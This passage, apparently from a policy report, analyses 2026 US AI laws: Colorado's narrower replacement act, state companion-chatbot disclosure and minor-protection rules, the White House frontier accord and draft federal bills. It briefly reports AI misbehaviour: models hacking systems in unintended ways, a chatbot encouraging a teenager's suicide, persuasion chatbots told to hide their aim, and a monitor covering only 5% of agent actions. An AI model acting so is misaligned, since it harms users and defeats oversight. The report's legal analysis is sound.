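Accounts differ on what stopped enforcement. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that the court issued a temporary restraining order on April 27. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed after the suit that he would not enforce the law that summer while new legislation was pending. Both may be true, and in either case the act was unlikely to bind anyone in June.

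Colorado replaced the act in two weeks, after two years of stalemate. Rodriguez, who had written the first act, also sponsored the new one, SB 26-189. FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) lists the bill's introduction on May 1, votes in the Senate on May 7 and the House on May 9, and Polis's signature on May 14. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new act applies to decisions from January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

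### What the replacement keeps and drops

| Subject | 2024 act, which never took effect | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "High-risk" AI that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one | Technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision |
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care required | No new duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
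| Risk-management programme | Required | Not required |
| Impact assessment | Every year | Not required |
| Notice | Before the decision, with reasons if it goes against the person | Before the decision, with an account of the software's role within 30 days if it goes against the person |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| Contracts that shift the cost of a company's own discrimination | No rule | Void |
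| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general, usually after 60 days to fix the violation |

The new act replaces most duties to prevent harm with rights that people can use afterwards. Suppose an employer in Denver uses ranking software and rejects an applicant on March 1, 2027. The employer must already have told applicants about the software, which it can do with a prominent link near the application form. By March 31 it must send the applicant a plain description of the decision and the software's part in it, and explain how she can find out more.

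She can then correct errors of fact, such as a missing degree, but she cannot have the score corrected. She can also ask for a review by a trained person who has authority to overturn the decision and who considers the evidence directly rather than simply deferring to the software. The employer must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If 949 others were rejected the same day, the employer might argue that reviewing every rejection would cost too much. The attorney general must issue rules on this section by January 2027, and they could settle when an employer can use that argument.

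If the employer ignores her, she cannot sue under the act. She can complain to the attorney general, who usually has to give the employer 60 days to comply before taking action, unless the employer broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the act's first budget year, assuming the work would take less than half of one full-time employee's time. With so little staff time and no private suits, the rights may depend heavily on employers' willingness to respect them.

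She could still sue under Colorado's older discrimination laws, and the new act may help her. It confirms that both the employer and the software vendor can be liable, and it requires courts to divide the fault between them. It also voids any contract in which one of them agrees to pay for the other's discrimination. Holland & Knight (2026) says this change calls for immediate review of AI vendor contracts. A vendor that cannot pass the cost to its customers has a stronger reason to test its product, even though the law no longer requires it to.

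The act adds less for lenders, because federal law already requires them to send a notice when they refuse credit, and Colorado will accept that notice if it also contains the information the state requires. Insurers that fall under Colorado's existing rules on insurance algorithms count as compliant when they sell or price insurance. Most of the act does not apply to hospitals and other organisations covered by federal health privacy law, except when they make employment decisions.

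Dropping the impact assessments is the greatest loss. Rejected applicants see only their own results, and a reviewer who looks at one file may find nothing wrong with it. An assessment of thousands of applications could show that the software consistently ranked older people lower. But companies would have written these assessments themselves, and Scherer warned in 2024 that self-assessment brings conflicts of interest. How much protection Colorado gave up depends on how honestly companies would have done the assessments.

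Workday's model does not explain this outcome. Colorado's law is weaker than the model in one respect, because the state has now abandoned the impact assessments that Workday included. But its coverage is broader. Under the act, software "materially influences" a decision if it affects the outcome and is more than a minor factor, and ranking and scoring are listed as examples. The law would cover the recruiter with 1,000 applications, who could probably have avoided coverage under Workday's wording.

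The act may have a loophole, because it excludes a tool that someone uses only to "summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. A program that reduces each CV to three lines gives no score, but what it leaves out could get an applicant rejected. An applicant's lawyers would argue that such a program does more than summarise if its wording steers the reader, and the attorney general has the power to clarify what counts as material influence.

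### Why the first law did not lock anything in

Colorado's 2024 act might have been hard to repeal because it was the first of its kind, it had national attention, and legislators in other states were already using similar texts. But companies had little stake in keeping it. By May 2026 some had presumably begun to prepare, but the act had not yet required any of them to complete an assessment, and each delay gave them a reason to wait.

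Virginia's privacy act took effect in January 2023 and companies built compliance systems around it. Trade groups could then argue that any departure from it would add costs. TechNet, the technology executives' association, told a Minnesota legislator in January 2024 that 12 states had borrowed from the Virginia and Connecticut framework, and that each new concept could confuse consumers and raise costs. No one could make that argument for Colorado's act. A company that wanted uniform rules had good reason to support repeal, since no other state had a comparable law in force.

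The two histories also differ in industry support. Technology companies promoted the Virginia text from state to state, but they gave Colorado's act qualified approval at best, and one of them sued. A template with a strong first sponsor but few defenders elsewhere is easy to abandon. This suggests that the date a law takes effect may matter more for lock-in than the date a governor signs it.

### Whether the narrower text is the new template

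Morrison Foerster (2026) expects SB 26-189 to keep shaping how states regulate AI, despite its lighter duties. The law has some of the features that made SB 53 attractive to New York. A legislature has passed it, the governor who doubted the first version signed it, and its drafters have already negotiated exceptions for banks, insurers and hospitals, so a state that copied it would avoid repeating those fights.

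But Polis signed it in mid-May, when many legislatures had finished or nearly finished their sessions, so few had a chance to copy it in 2026. The attorney general's rules will supply much of the detail, and xAI's challenge could still weaken or delay the law. Lowenstein Sandler also points to a federal executive order that challenges state AI laws. A cautious drafter might wait to see how much of the law survives before copying it.

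Connecticut, where Maroney's original bill failed, covered AI in employment and chatbots together in a 2026 measure, SB 5, rather than in one general law on consequential decisions. If other states do the same, Colorado's list of covered fields may have less influence than individual provisions such as the definition of human review or the ban on shifting liability.

Legislators can also still copy Colorado's 2024 text. Illinois built its audit requirement from clauses that legislators in California and New York had abandoned, and a state could revive Colorado's impact assessments in the same way. If a legislature starts from the 2026 text instead, a copied error may reveal the borrowing. That text's exclusion for summarising tools refers to "human review of administrative processing", where "of" looks like a typo for "or".

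## Chatbot disclosure: from sales bots to companions for minors

The chatbot rules in Connecticut's SB 5 belong to a line of state laws that began in California in 2018, with a ban on bots that pose as people to sell something or sway a vote. Later legislators applied the same remedy, a notice that the user is talking to a machine, to companion chatbots, which people use as friends or partners. They were concerned about suicide and emotional dependence.

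### California's 2018 bot law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) makes it illegal to use a bot online to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity. The law applies only if the user also intends to deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote in an election. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law took effect in July 2019, and *I Am Robot*, a guide by the law firm Perkins Coie, calls it the first of its kind in the country.

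Suppose a mattress shop runs a chatbot called Anna that claims to be human. If Anna's information about the mattresses is accurate, the shop may be within the law, because it has not deceived anyone about the product. If the shop has programmed Anna to say she slept well on one, it has probably broken the law. A clear notice that Anna is a bot would protect the shop from this law in both cases, though other consumer laws would still forbid the false story.

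Proving intent is hard, and the law specifies no penalty or enforcer. A prosecutor could presumably rely on the state's general law against unlawful business practices. There appears to be no reported case under the bot law, so courts have had little chance to interpret its terms.

In 2025 Assemblymember Lori Wilson tried to extend the law to every bot that a reasonable person could mistake for a human, whatever its purpose. *AB 410*, a staff analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes amendments that would require a bot to identify itself at first contact and answer truthfully if asked. Public prosecutors could seek $1,000 per violation. The bill passed the Assembly, but a Senate committee held it in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

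### From transactions to relationships

Utah passed an AI disclosure law in 2024. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers since August 2, 2026, to make sure users know they are dealing with AI. The EU rule does not depend on proof of deceit.

New York and California passed the first American laws on companion chatbots in 2025. New York's law requires operators to give every user a notice at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and again at least every three hours if the conversation continues (New York State Legislature, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025). Operators must also make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service, according to Fenwick's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

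An earlier New York bill, the State Assembly's *A. 6767* (2025), was stricter. It would have required a warning in capital letters of at least 16-point type, including the sentence "It is unable to feel human emotion". It would also have let people sue operators whose violations injured them. The enacted law has neither provision. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* reports that only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day that go to a suicide prevention fund.

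California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed that October, was the first of these laws with protections specifically for minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. It also lets people sue if a violation injures them (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

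At least seven more states, including Connecticut, had passed companion chatbot laws by the time Connecticut's governor signed SB 5 in late May 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* also lists Washington, Oregon, Nebraska, Idaho, Iowa and Georgia. The table compares four of the laws.

| Provision | California, 2018 | New York, 2025 | California SB 243, 2025 | Connecticut SB 5, 2026 |
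|---|---|---|---|---|
| When a notice is due | Needed to avoid liability for a deceptive sales or election bot | Always | If a reasonable person would be misled, and always for known minors | If a reasonable person would think the companion human |
| Repeated reminders | None | Every three hours | Every three hours for known minors, with advice to take a break | Hourly for minors and three-hourly for adults, unless a notice stays on screen |
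| Self-harm protocol | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, and it also covers physical violence |
| Special limits for minors | None | None | Reasonable measures against sexual images and urging sexual conduct | Also bars romance and manipulative ways of prolonging use |
| Enforcement | None specified | Attorney general | Injured users can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, if greater | Attorney general, with private suits over minors in dispute |
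| Shared wording | "Clear, conspicuous" notice | Reminder clause close to SB 243's | Reminder clause close to New York's | Definitions from both 2025 laws |

The link between the 2018 law and its successors is loose. "Clear and conspicuous" is standard legal language that also appears in the actors' contracts, and unlike the 2018 law, none of the companion laws requires proof of intent. A California Legislature analysis of SB 243 lists a definition of "bot" as existing law, but its wording matches the AB 410 analysis rather than the text enacted in 2018. Staff probably copied the mistake from one document to another. This suggests they were aware of the old law, but it isn't evidence that they based SB 243 on it.

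The companion laws share much more with each other. New York's and California's reminder clauses both contain the words "at least every three hours for continuing", and three hours is an arbitrary interval. New York enacted its version about five months earlier, so California may have copied it, but both states could also have taken the clause from a common source.

Connecticut combined California's and New York's laws, reusing some of their wording verbatim. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) defines a companion as a system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs", which is California's phrase, and its exclusions for video games and voice assistants are nearly the same as California's. Its definition of self-harm is identical to the one in the New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*.

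### What Connecticut added for minors

Most of Connecticut's additions are design duties, which govern how a chatbot behaves rather than what its operator discloses. An operator must take measures to stop a companion from excessively praising users under 18, feigning loneliness when they want to leave, encouraging them to keep secrets from their parents, or suggesting that they must spend money to preserve the relationship. The companion also may not discourage a minor from seeking help from a mental health professional or a suitable adult.

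These duties apply if the operator "knows, or has reason to believe" that the user is a minor, while California's apply only if the operator knows. A user who keeps asking for help with ninth-grade homework might therefore have more protection in Connecticut. However, the measures need only "meet or exceed industry standards", so the duty may be weak if those standards are low.

Lawyers disagree about who can enforce this part. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reads it as allowing private suits, while Future of Privacy Forum says only the attorney general can enforce it. The section gives enforcement "solely" to the attorney general, which supports the Forum's reading. But it omits the explicit bar on private suits found in the preceding section, and a plaintiff could argue that the omission was deliberate.

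### A notice for a different harm

In the mattress example, a notice tells customers before they buy that Anna is a program, so they can discount her story and buy elsewhere. Legislators wrote the companion laws in response to a different problem. PPC Land reports that Saud Anwar, a Connecticut senator who supported SB 5, cited a teenage boy who died by suicide after a chatbot encouraged him. Knowing that the chatbot was a machine would not necessarily have made its encouragement less dangerous.

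New York has also given the notice a new purpose. The governor's announcement, which Flack Broadcasting carried, lists the reminders under the heading "Interrupt extended use", which suggests they are meant to break up long sessions as well as inform users. California's reminder to take a break serves a similar purpose.

The intervals limit how often such a pause can occur, so a habit of short daily sessions can grow without any mid-conversation reminder. A 15-year-old who talks to a companion for 50 minutes every evening would see New York's notice at the start, but never the three-hour reminders or Connecticut's hourly ones. If she talked for two and a half hours, Connecticut would require two more reminders, provided the companion could pass for human and had no permanent notice on screen. New York and California would still require none.

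### Experiments on telling people

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran the most direct test of a label that only identifies a chatbot as AI, just before the European rule took effect. They had 1,500 British adults discuss one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot that argued for an assigned position. One group saw no label. Another saw a card beforehand and a permanent banner identifying the chatbot as AI. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and told it to hide its aim. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

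| Information given | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's intent and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no meaningful difference to persuasion, to how warmly people felt about the chatbot, or to whether they thought it manipulative. This is probably because at least 98% of each group, including the one with no label, knew they had talked to an AI. People did notice the label, since 97.8% of those who saw only the label remembered it. Describing the chatbot's purpose, however, roughly halved its influence.

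A label can matter more when it corrects a false belief. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which 492 students spent 15 minutes trading answers to personal questions with an unseen partner. The researchers had prepared the partner's answers in advance, taking them from either people or a language model. In one study, they told some participants that the partner was human and others that it was an AI, regardless of the truth. Participants who thought their partner was an AI wrote shorter replies and felt less close to it than the others did, but they still grew closer to it during the exchange.

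The two results are compatible. Kleinert and colleagues compared people who believed they had a human partner with people who did not, whereas almost nobody in the British experiment needed to be told that their partner was not human. Companion users are usually more like the British participants, because they chose an app that advertises an artificial friend. *Manipulation and the AI Act*, a 2025 paper on chatbots and European law, describes users of the companion app Replika who considered it a friend while knowing it was not human. The paper also argues that transparency duties may deepen users' trust.

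*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) asked 284 children aged 11 to 15, each with a parent, to read two short conversations between a chatbot and a pupil whose classmates had ignored her ideas. In one, the chatbot used phrases such as "I care". In the other, it stated that AI has no feelings and gave similar advice in a more neutral tone. On a five-point scale, the children rated the neutral chatbot lower for emotional closeness (2.83 against 3.62) and trust (3.64 against 3.95). Children who preferred the warmer chatbot tended to have more stress and anxiety and poorer relationships with family and peers.

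This result supports Connecticut's approach more than New York's. The two chatbots differed in their whole manner, so the result is weak evidence about what a notice would achieve if the chatbot stayed just as affectionate. The children were also reading someone else's conversation, which may feel quite different from confiding in a chatbot for months.

Less trust might mean less dependence. In a longer randomised study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), participants who trusted the chatbot more were also more emotionally dependent on it at the end. But the study did not randomly assign trust, so dependence may have produced the trust. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises another trial, in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games daily for 21 days. The companion had no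 overall effect on loneliness or relationships. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary users, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms such as suicide.

Reminders might also hurt some of the people they are meant to protect. In an opinion paper described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that a lonely person may feel lonelier when told that their one source of support is not human. People may also confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge them, and confiding tends to strengthen attachment. An experiment by Ho and colleagues fits part of this argument, finding that emotional disclosure had similar effects whether participants believed they were talking to a chatbot or a person, according to *Before Bringing It Up* (2026).

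By contrast, an opinion article in Undark (2025) calls for frequent reminders instead of a single disclosure, along with duties to stop echoing a user's delusions and to direct people in crisis to human help. None of these experiments tested hourly or three-hourly reminders on minors who already used a companion, so legislators chose both intervals without direct evidence that either works.

### Whether the early law helped

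The best case for the 2018 law is that it gave legislators a modest rule that courts were likely to accept. A state that forbids a chatbot to express affection restricts what it says, which invites a First Amendment challenge. A disclosure rule doesn't restrict the rest of the conversation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a federal appeals court as saying that judges review such rules less strictly and "routinely" uphold them. Even Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group that opposed AB 410, praised the 2018 law for targeting bots that deceive people for money or votes.

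But a law can be "constitutionally safer" without having been tested in court. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that requiring a notice for all chatbots, including harmless ones, would violate the First Amendment. The committee thought that debatable, partly because a generative model's output is less clearly a person's own speech than a script is. The companion laws avoid some of this difficulty by covering fewer chatbots, and supporters can defend the notice even if a court strikes down a more ambitious duty in the same law.

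The argument against the early law is that it made notices the obvious answer to any chatbot problem. A notice costs the operator little and leaves a profitable design unchanged. Once notices were the standard remedy, legislators could look stricter by requiring them more often. Washington, Georgia and Connecticut require reminders for minors every hour, while California and Oregon require them every three hours, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). If users already know what a reminder contains, showing it three times as often may achieve little. Legislators also rely on notice outside companion chatbots, as in SB 5's employment rules, which use it instead of audits. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that labelling rules inherited from debates about online content are "probably the wrong template" for persuasive chatbots.

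An alternative proposal published by Tech Policy Press combined regular disclaimers with daily limits, erased memories and a ban on simulated empathy, but described even these as partial solutions. If describing a chatbot's purpose halves its power to persuade, a better disclosure rule could require companion operators to tell users when a product is designed to keep them talking. Nobody has shown that this would reduce attachment, and it would depend on operators describing their designs honestly.

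The history does not support the strongest form of this criticism. No known record shows a legislator giving up a design duty because a notice was available. New York dropped the right to sue and the sentence about emotion but kept the reminders, for reasons that are unclear. In California, the attempt to extend the 2018 law failed the same year SB 243 passed with a self-harm protocol and a right to sue. Connecticut then copied definitions from both 2025 laws and added the rules on manipulation, which address dependence much more directly.

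The early law therefore looks more like a minimum for later laws than a limit on them. But its main contribution, the notice that a user is talking to a machine, is probably the least useful part of the companion laws for a teenager who already knows this.

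## The 2026 White House accord and the attempts at a national rule

States have written most of America's AI rules because Congress has passed no general AI law. In September 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with six AI companies. Anthropic and members of Congress have drafted bills that would replace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois with a national rule.

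### Four layers of control

The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord on September 29, as did OpenAI's president. Trump calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his administration's new term for AI, but the document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, by Mascellino (2026), describes the document as two pages long, with one page of signatures.

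Most of the text appears in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
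2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" separately assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

If a model breaks into another company's computers during a test, the controls should detect the break-in, the internal team and the auditor should notice if the controls miss it, and the board committee should make sure the company fixes the fault. None of the four layers requires the company to withhold the model or tell the public.

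The first layer is broader than SB 53 in one respect, because it covers any unintended access, including hacks like the one on Hugging Face. But nobody can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A company that lied about its compliance might still face a claim under consumer protection law, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces. When Trump listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the commission.

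The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The 2023 White House pledges were more closely linked to legislation, since they were meant to last until regulations replaced them. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". Trump compared it to a constitution, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation.

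### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what the companies agreed to. By December 31, 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says each company will also "aim to" have its board committee meet by then to review compliance.

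Under these dates, a company must choose its auditor up to a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to use. The companies also set no date for finishing an audit, so the board committee may meet before it has one to read.

### The accord beside the 2023 pledges and the Illinois law

| Point | White House pledges, 2023 | White House accord, 2026 | Illinois audit duty |
|---|---|---|---|
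| Companies covered | Seven at first, later 16 | Six | Every large frontier developer |
| Dangers covered | Weapons, hacking and self-replication, among others | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to systems | Catastrophic risks, as the developer's framework treats them |
| Outside check | Some outside oversight, with no auditor named | An auditor or evaluator | An auditor |
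| When | No date | Hired by the end of 2026, with no date for finishing | Every year from 2028 |
| Question for the auditor | None | Do the controls operate "as intended"? | Did the developer comply with the act and its own framework? |
| Who may audit | No rule | "Independent", with no definition | Someone with frontier safety expertise and no financial interest in the developer |
| What the public sees | A report on each model's abilities and limits | Nothing required | A summary and a redacted copy of the audit |
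| Theft of model weights | Safeguards promised | Not named in the four layers | The framework must address it |
| If a company fails | No penalty | No penalty | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |

The accord improves on the 2023 pledges by requiring someone outside the company to examine its controls and by making the company's directors responsible for the result. But it drops the promise of public reports, so a company could meet every commitment without publishing anything for researchers such as Wang and colleagues to score.

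### Where the audit came from

The accord came late enough to have borrowed from state law. Illinois's governor had signed the audit duty into law twelve weeks earlier, and two of the accord's signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, had supported that duty. Both the law and the accord refer to internal controls and an independent outside auditor.

But the accord has none of the Illinois clause's distinctive wording, such as the test of whether a developer has "substantially complied". Neither the White House nor the companies are known to have credited a state law. The accord could also have drawn on a federal bill that included independent verification, which members of the House had circulated in June, before the Illinois governor signed.

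The accord resembles the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 more closely than it resembles the Illinois audit clause. The act, which Congress passed after the accounting scandal at Enron, requires managers of listed companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting. An outside auditor must also examine those controls at larger companies, and an independent board committee oversees the auditor. The accord has the same parts, including the board committee, which the Illinois clause lacks. Jay Clayton, who chairs the AI task force, used to head the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces Sarbanes-Oxley. That does not show that he drafted the accord, and executives of large companies would know the model anyway. On this evidence, the accord's similarities to the Illinois clause arose independently.

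### Who may audit, and against what

If the accord's structure does come from financial auditing, it lacks the rules that make financial audits useful. Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune, that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An evaluator could help design a company's controls and then issue a favourable report on them. Two companies could both honour the accord with audits of very different quality.

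Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would benefit if companies had to hire accredited assessors. The gap she describes is still real, and the Illinois law partly fills it.

The standard, like the choice of auditor, is left open. Suppose a company designs a monitor to check 5% of its AI agents' actions, and it does so reliably. An auditor should find that the monitor operates as intended, even if the other 95% included a break-in. The Illinois compliance audit has a similar weakness.

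Opinion on self-regulation is divided. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the accord as a positive step that leaves questions open. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that self-regulation needs the backing of binding enforcement or federal oversight.

### Testing before release

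The administration had already set up another voluntary arrangement. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which invites developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for national security risks before release. Newsday (2026) reports that the government would have up to a month for this review. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

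This goes further than the accord in one way, because government experts see the model before the public does. But the government has kept the detailed testing framework confidential. In September a group of advocates wrote to the president urging him to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Keeping particular tests secret is defensible, because a published test for weapons knowledge could help someone seeking that knowledge. But with the whole procedure secret, state legislators cannot copy what works in it or correct what doesn't.

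### The bills in Congress

The main frontier bill is the FRONTIER Act, listed as H.R. 9925 in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. It grew out of a June discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which has a section on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protections. California's law includes transparency and whistleblower protections, and Illinois's includes all three. The overlap is structural, and a drafter could have taken these parts from the states or from advocates who worked on the state bills.

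The FRONTIER Act is stricter than Illinois about who may check a developer. It would require outside evaluators to meet standards and be licensed, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). In return, it would displace state laws that govern frontier AI, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It explicitly exempts state laws on child safety and some other subjects, so Connecticut's rules on chatbots and minors would probably survive.

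Senate negotiators considered a stronger measure. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government stop the release of an unsafe model. The draft would have overridden state AI laws, but it would also have revived nationally something like the ban on unreasonably risky releases that the enacted state laws left out. A duty of care is an old idea in negligence law, so its presence in the draft is not evidence that the senators copied a state bill.

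The Senate talks had stalled by the morning of September 29, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. The companies signed the accord later that day, so it did not cause the stalemate, though it may have reduced the pressure to end the stalemate.

Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Senator Mark Warner promised to keep pushing his AI safety bill after one Republican objection (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Because a single senator can stop a fast-tracked bill, we can't tell from these failed attempts how many senators would have voted for either bill.

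### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic had meanwhile written a model bill and was quietly showing it to members of Congress. Politico obtained the text and published it on October 16. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

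Those numbers match the ones in California's SB 53, and Politico noted that the language mirrors California's, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). In California, the numbers define the risks that a company must plan for, so a high number means less paperwork for the company. In Anthropic's draft, they also limit when the government may intervene, and the word "imminent" restricts intervention further.

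Suppose an outside evaluator finds that a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, but nobody is known to be trying to make one. The developer could argue that the risk is foreseeable but not imminent. To block the model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. The judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind SB 53, points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

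The rules for evaluators in Anthropic's draft partly resemble Illinois's. In both, the developer may pay the evaluator but may not make the payment depend on the result. The draft would also give evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent danger, the same time New York and Illinois give developers to report incidents. But evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves, which is weaker than Illinois's expertise rule. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expects auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

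The draft would add a narrow power to block a model, which none of the three state frontier laws gives a government. Hashim, whose article is openly critical, also considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI that automates AI research. But the draft would displace the three state laws and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would probably make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now. Florida, for example, has already sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards.

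There is a reasonable case for involving a judge. A government free to block models could use that power to punish a company it disliked, and Hashim himself calls the executive branch's treatment of Anthropic capricious. That risk justifies court review, but not a one-sided list of harms for the court to weigh. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic defended the bill as "sensible policies", then conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

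### The same words as a floor or a ceiling

If Congress enacted SB 53's duties word for word, their effect would depend on whether states could still go further. If they could, Illinois would keep its audit requirement and New York its faster reporting deadline, and developers everywhere would have to do at least what California requires. If Congress instead barred states from regulating the same risks, the audit requirement and the faster deadline would disappear, and California's duties would be the most that any frontier law could require until Congress acted again.

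A national rule that states cannot exceed could still be strict. The FRONTIER Act's licensed evaluators might protect the public better than Illinois's audit does. A catastrophe would not stop at a state border, which is a good argument for a national rule. The usual complaint about a patchwork of state laws is weaker here because the three frontier laws are so alike, but it would become stronger if the states began to diverge.

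The bigger difficulty is updating a national ceiling. If Congress had made SB 53 a ceiling in the autumn of 2025, Illinois could not have adopted its audit requirement the following year. Anthropic's draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so Congress would have to make every improvement itself. Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that promotes AI auditing, told Hashim that a law displacing state rules should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time". Congress has not kept pace. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the proposals of the House's AI task force had been "rendered obsolete", partly by advances in the technology.

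### Pressure on the states without a new law

The administration has also tried to restrain the states directly. An executive order of December 2025 set up a process for identifying state AI policies to challenge and linked that review to federal grants, according to Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. In January 2026 the Justice Department created a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court.

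An executive order cannot repeal a state law. To block one, the Justice Department has to convince a judge that it conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, and the loss of a grant only gives a state an incentive to change its law. The order may have made some legislators more cautious, but New York completed its frontier law in March 2026 and Illinois passed a stricter one that summer.

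Only Congress can displace the state laws outright. In March 2026, the administration released a legislative framework asking it to preempt state AI laws with a national policy (White House, 2026). Trump's opposition to new federal rules makes this harder, because members of Congress who want safety rules have little reason to give up the state laws without getting federal ones in return. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee that handles most technology bills, set out six principles for governing frontier AI in *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026).

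If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its current term ends in early January 2027, Obernolte and Trahan will have to introduce it again. The White House task force has until about mid-February to advise on how the government should handle AI, and it has commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biological risks and control of models, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). New York's law takes effect on January 1, the day after the companies' deadline for hiring their auditors.

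## What studies of copied laws have found

As of July 1, 2026, more than half of US states had together enacted over 100 new AI laws that term, according to Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*. Nearly all are too recent for anyone to have measured their effects. Researchers have had longer to study how governments copied earlier laws on subjects such as smoking, health insurance and self-defence.

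### Do governments copy what works?

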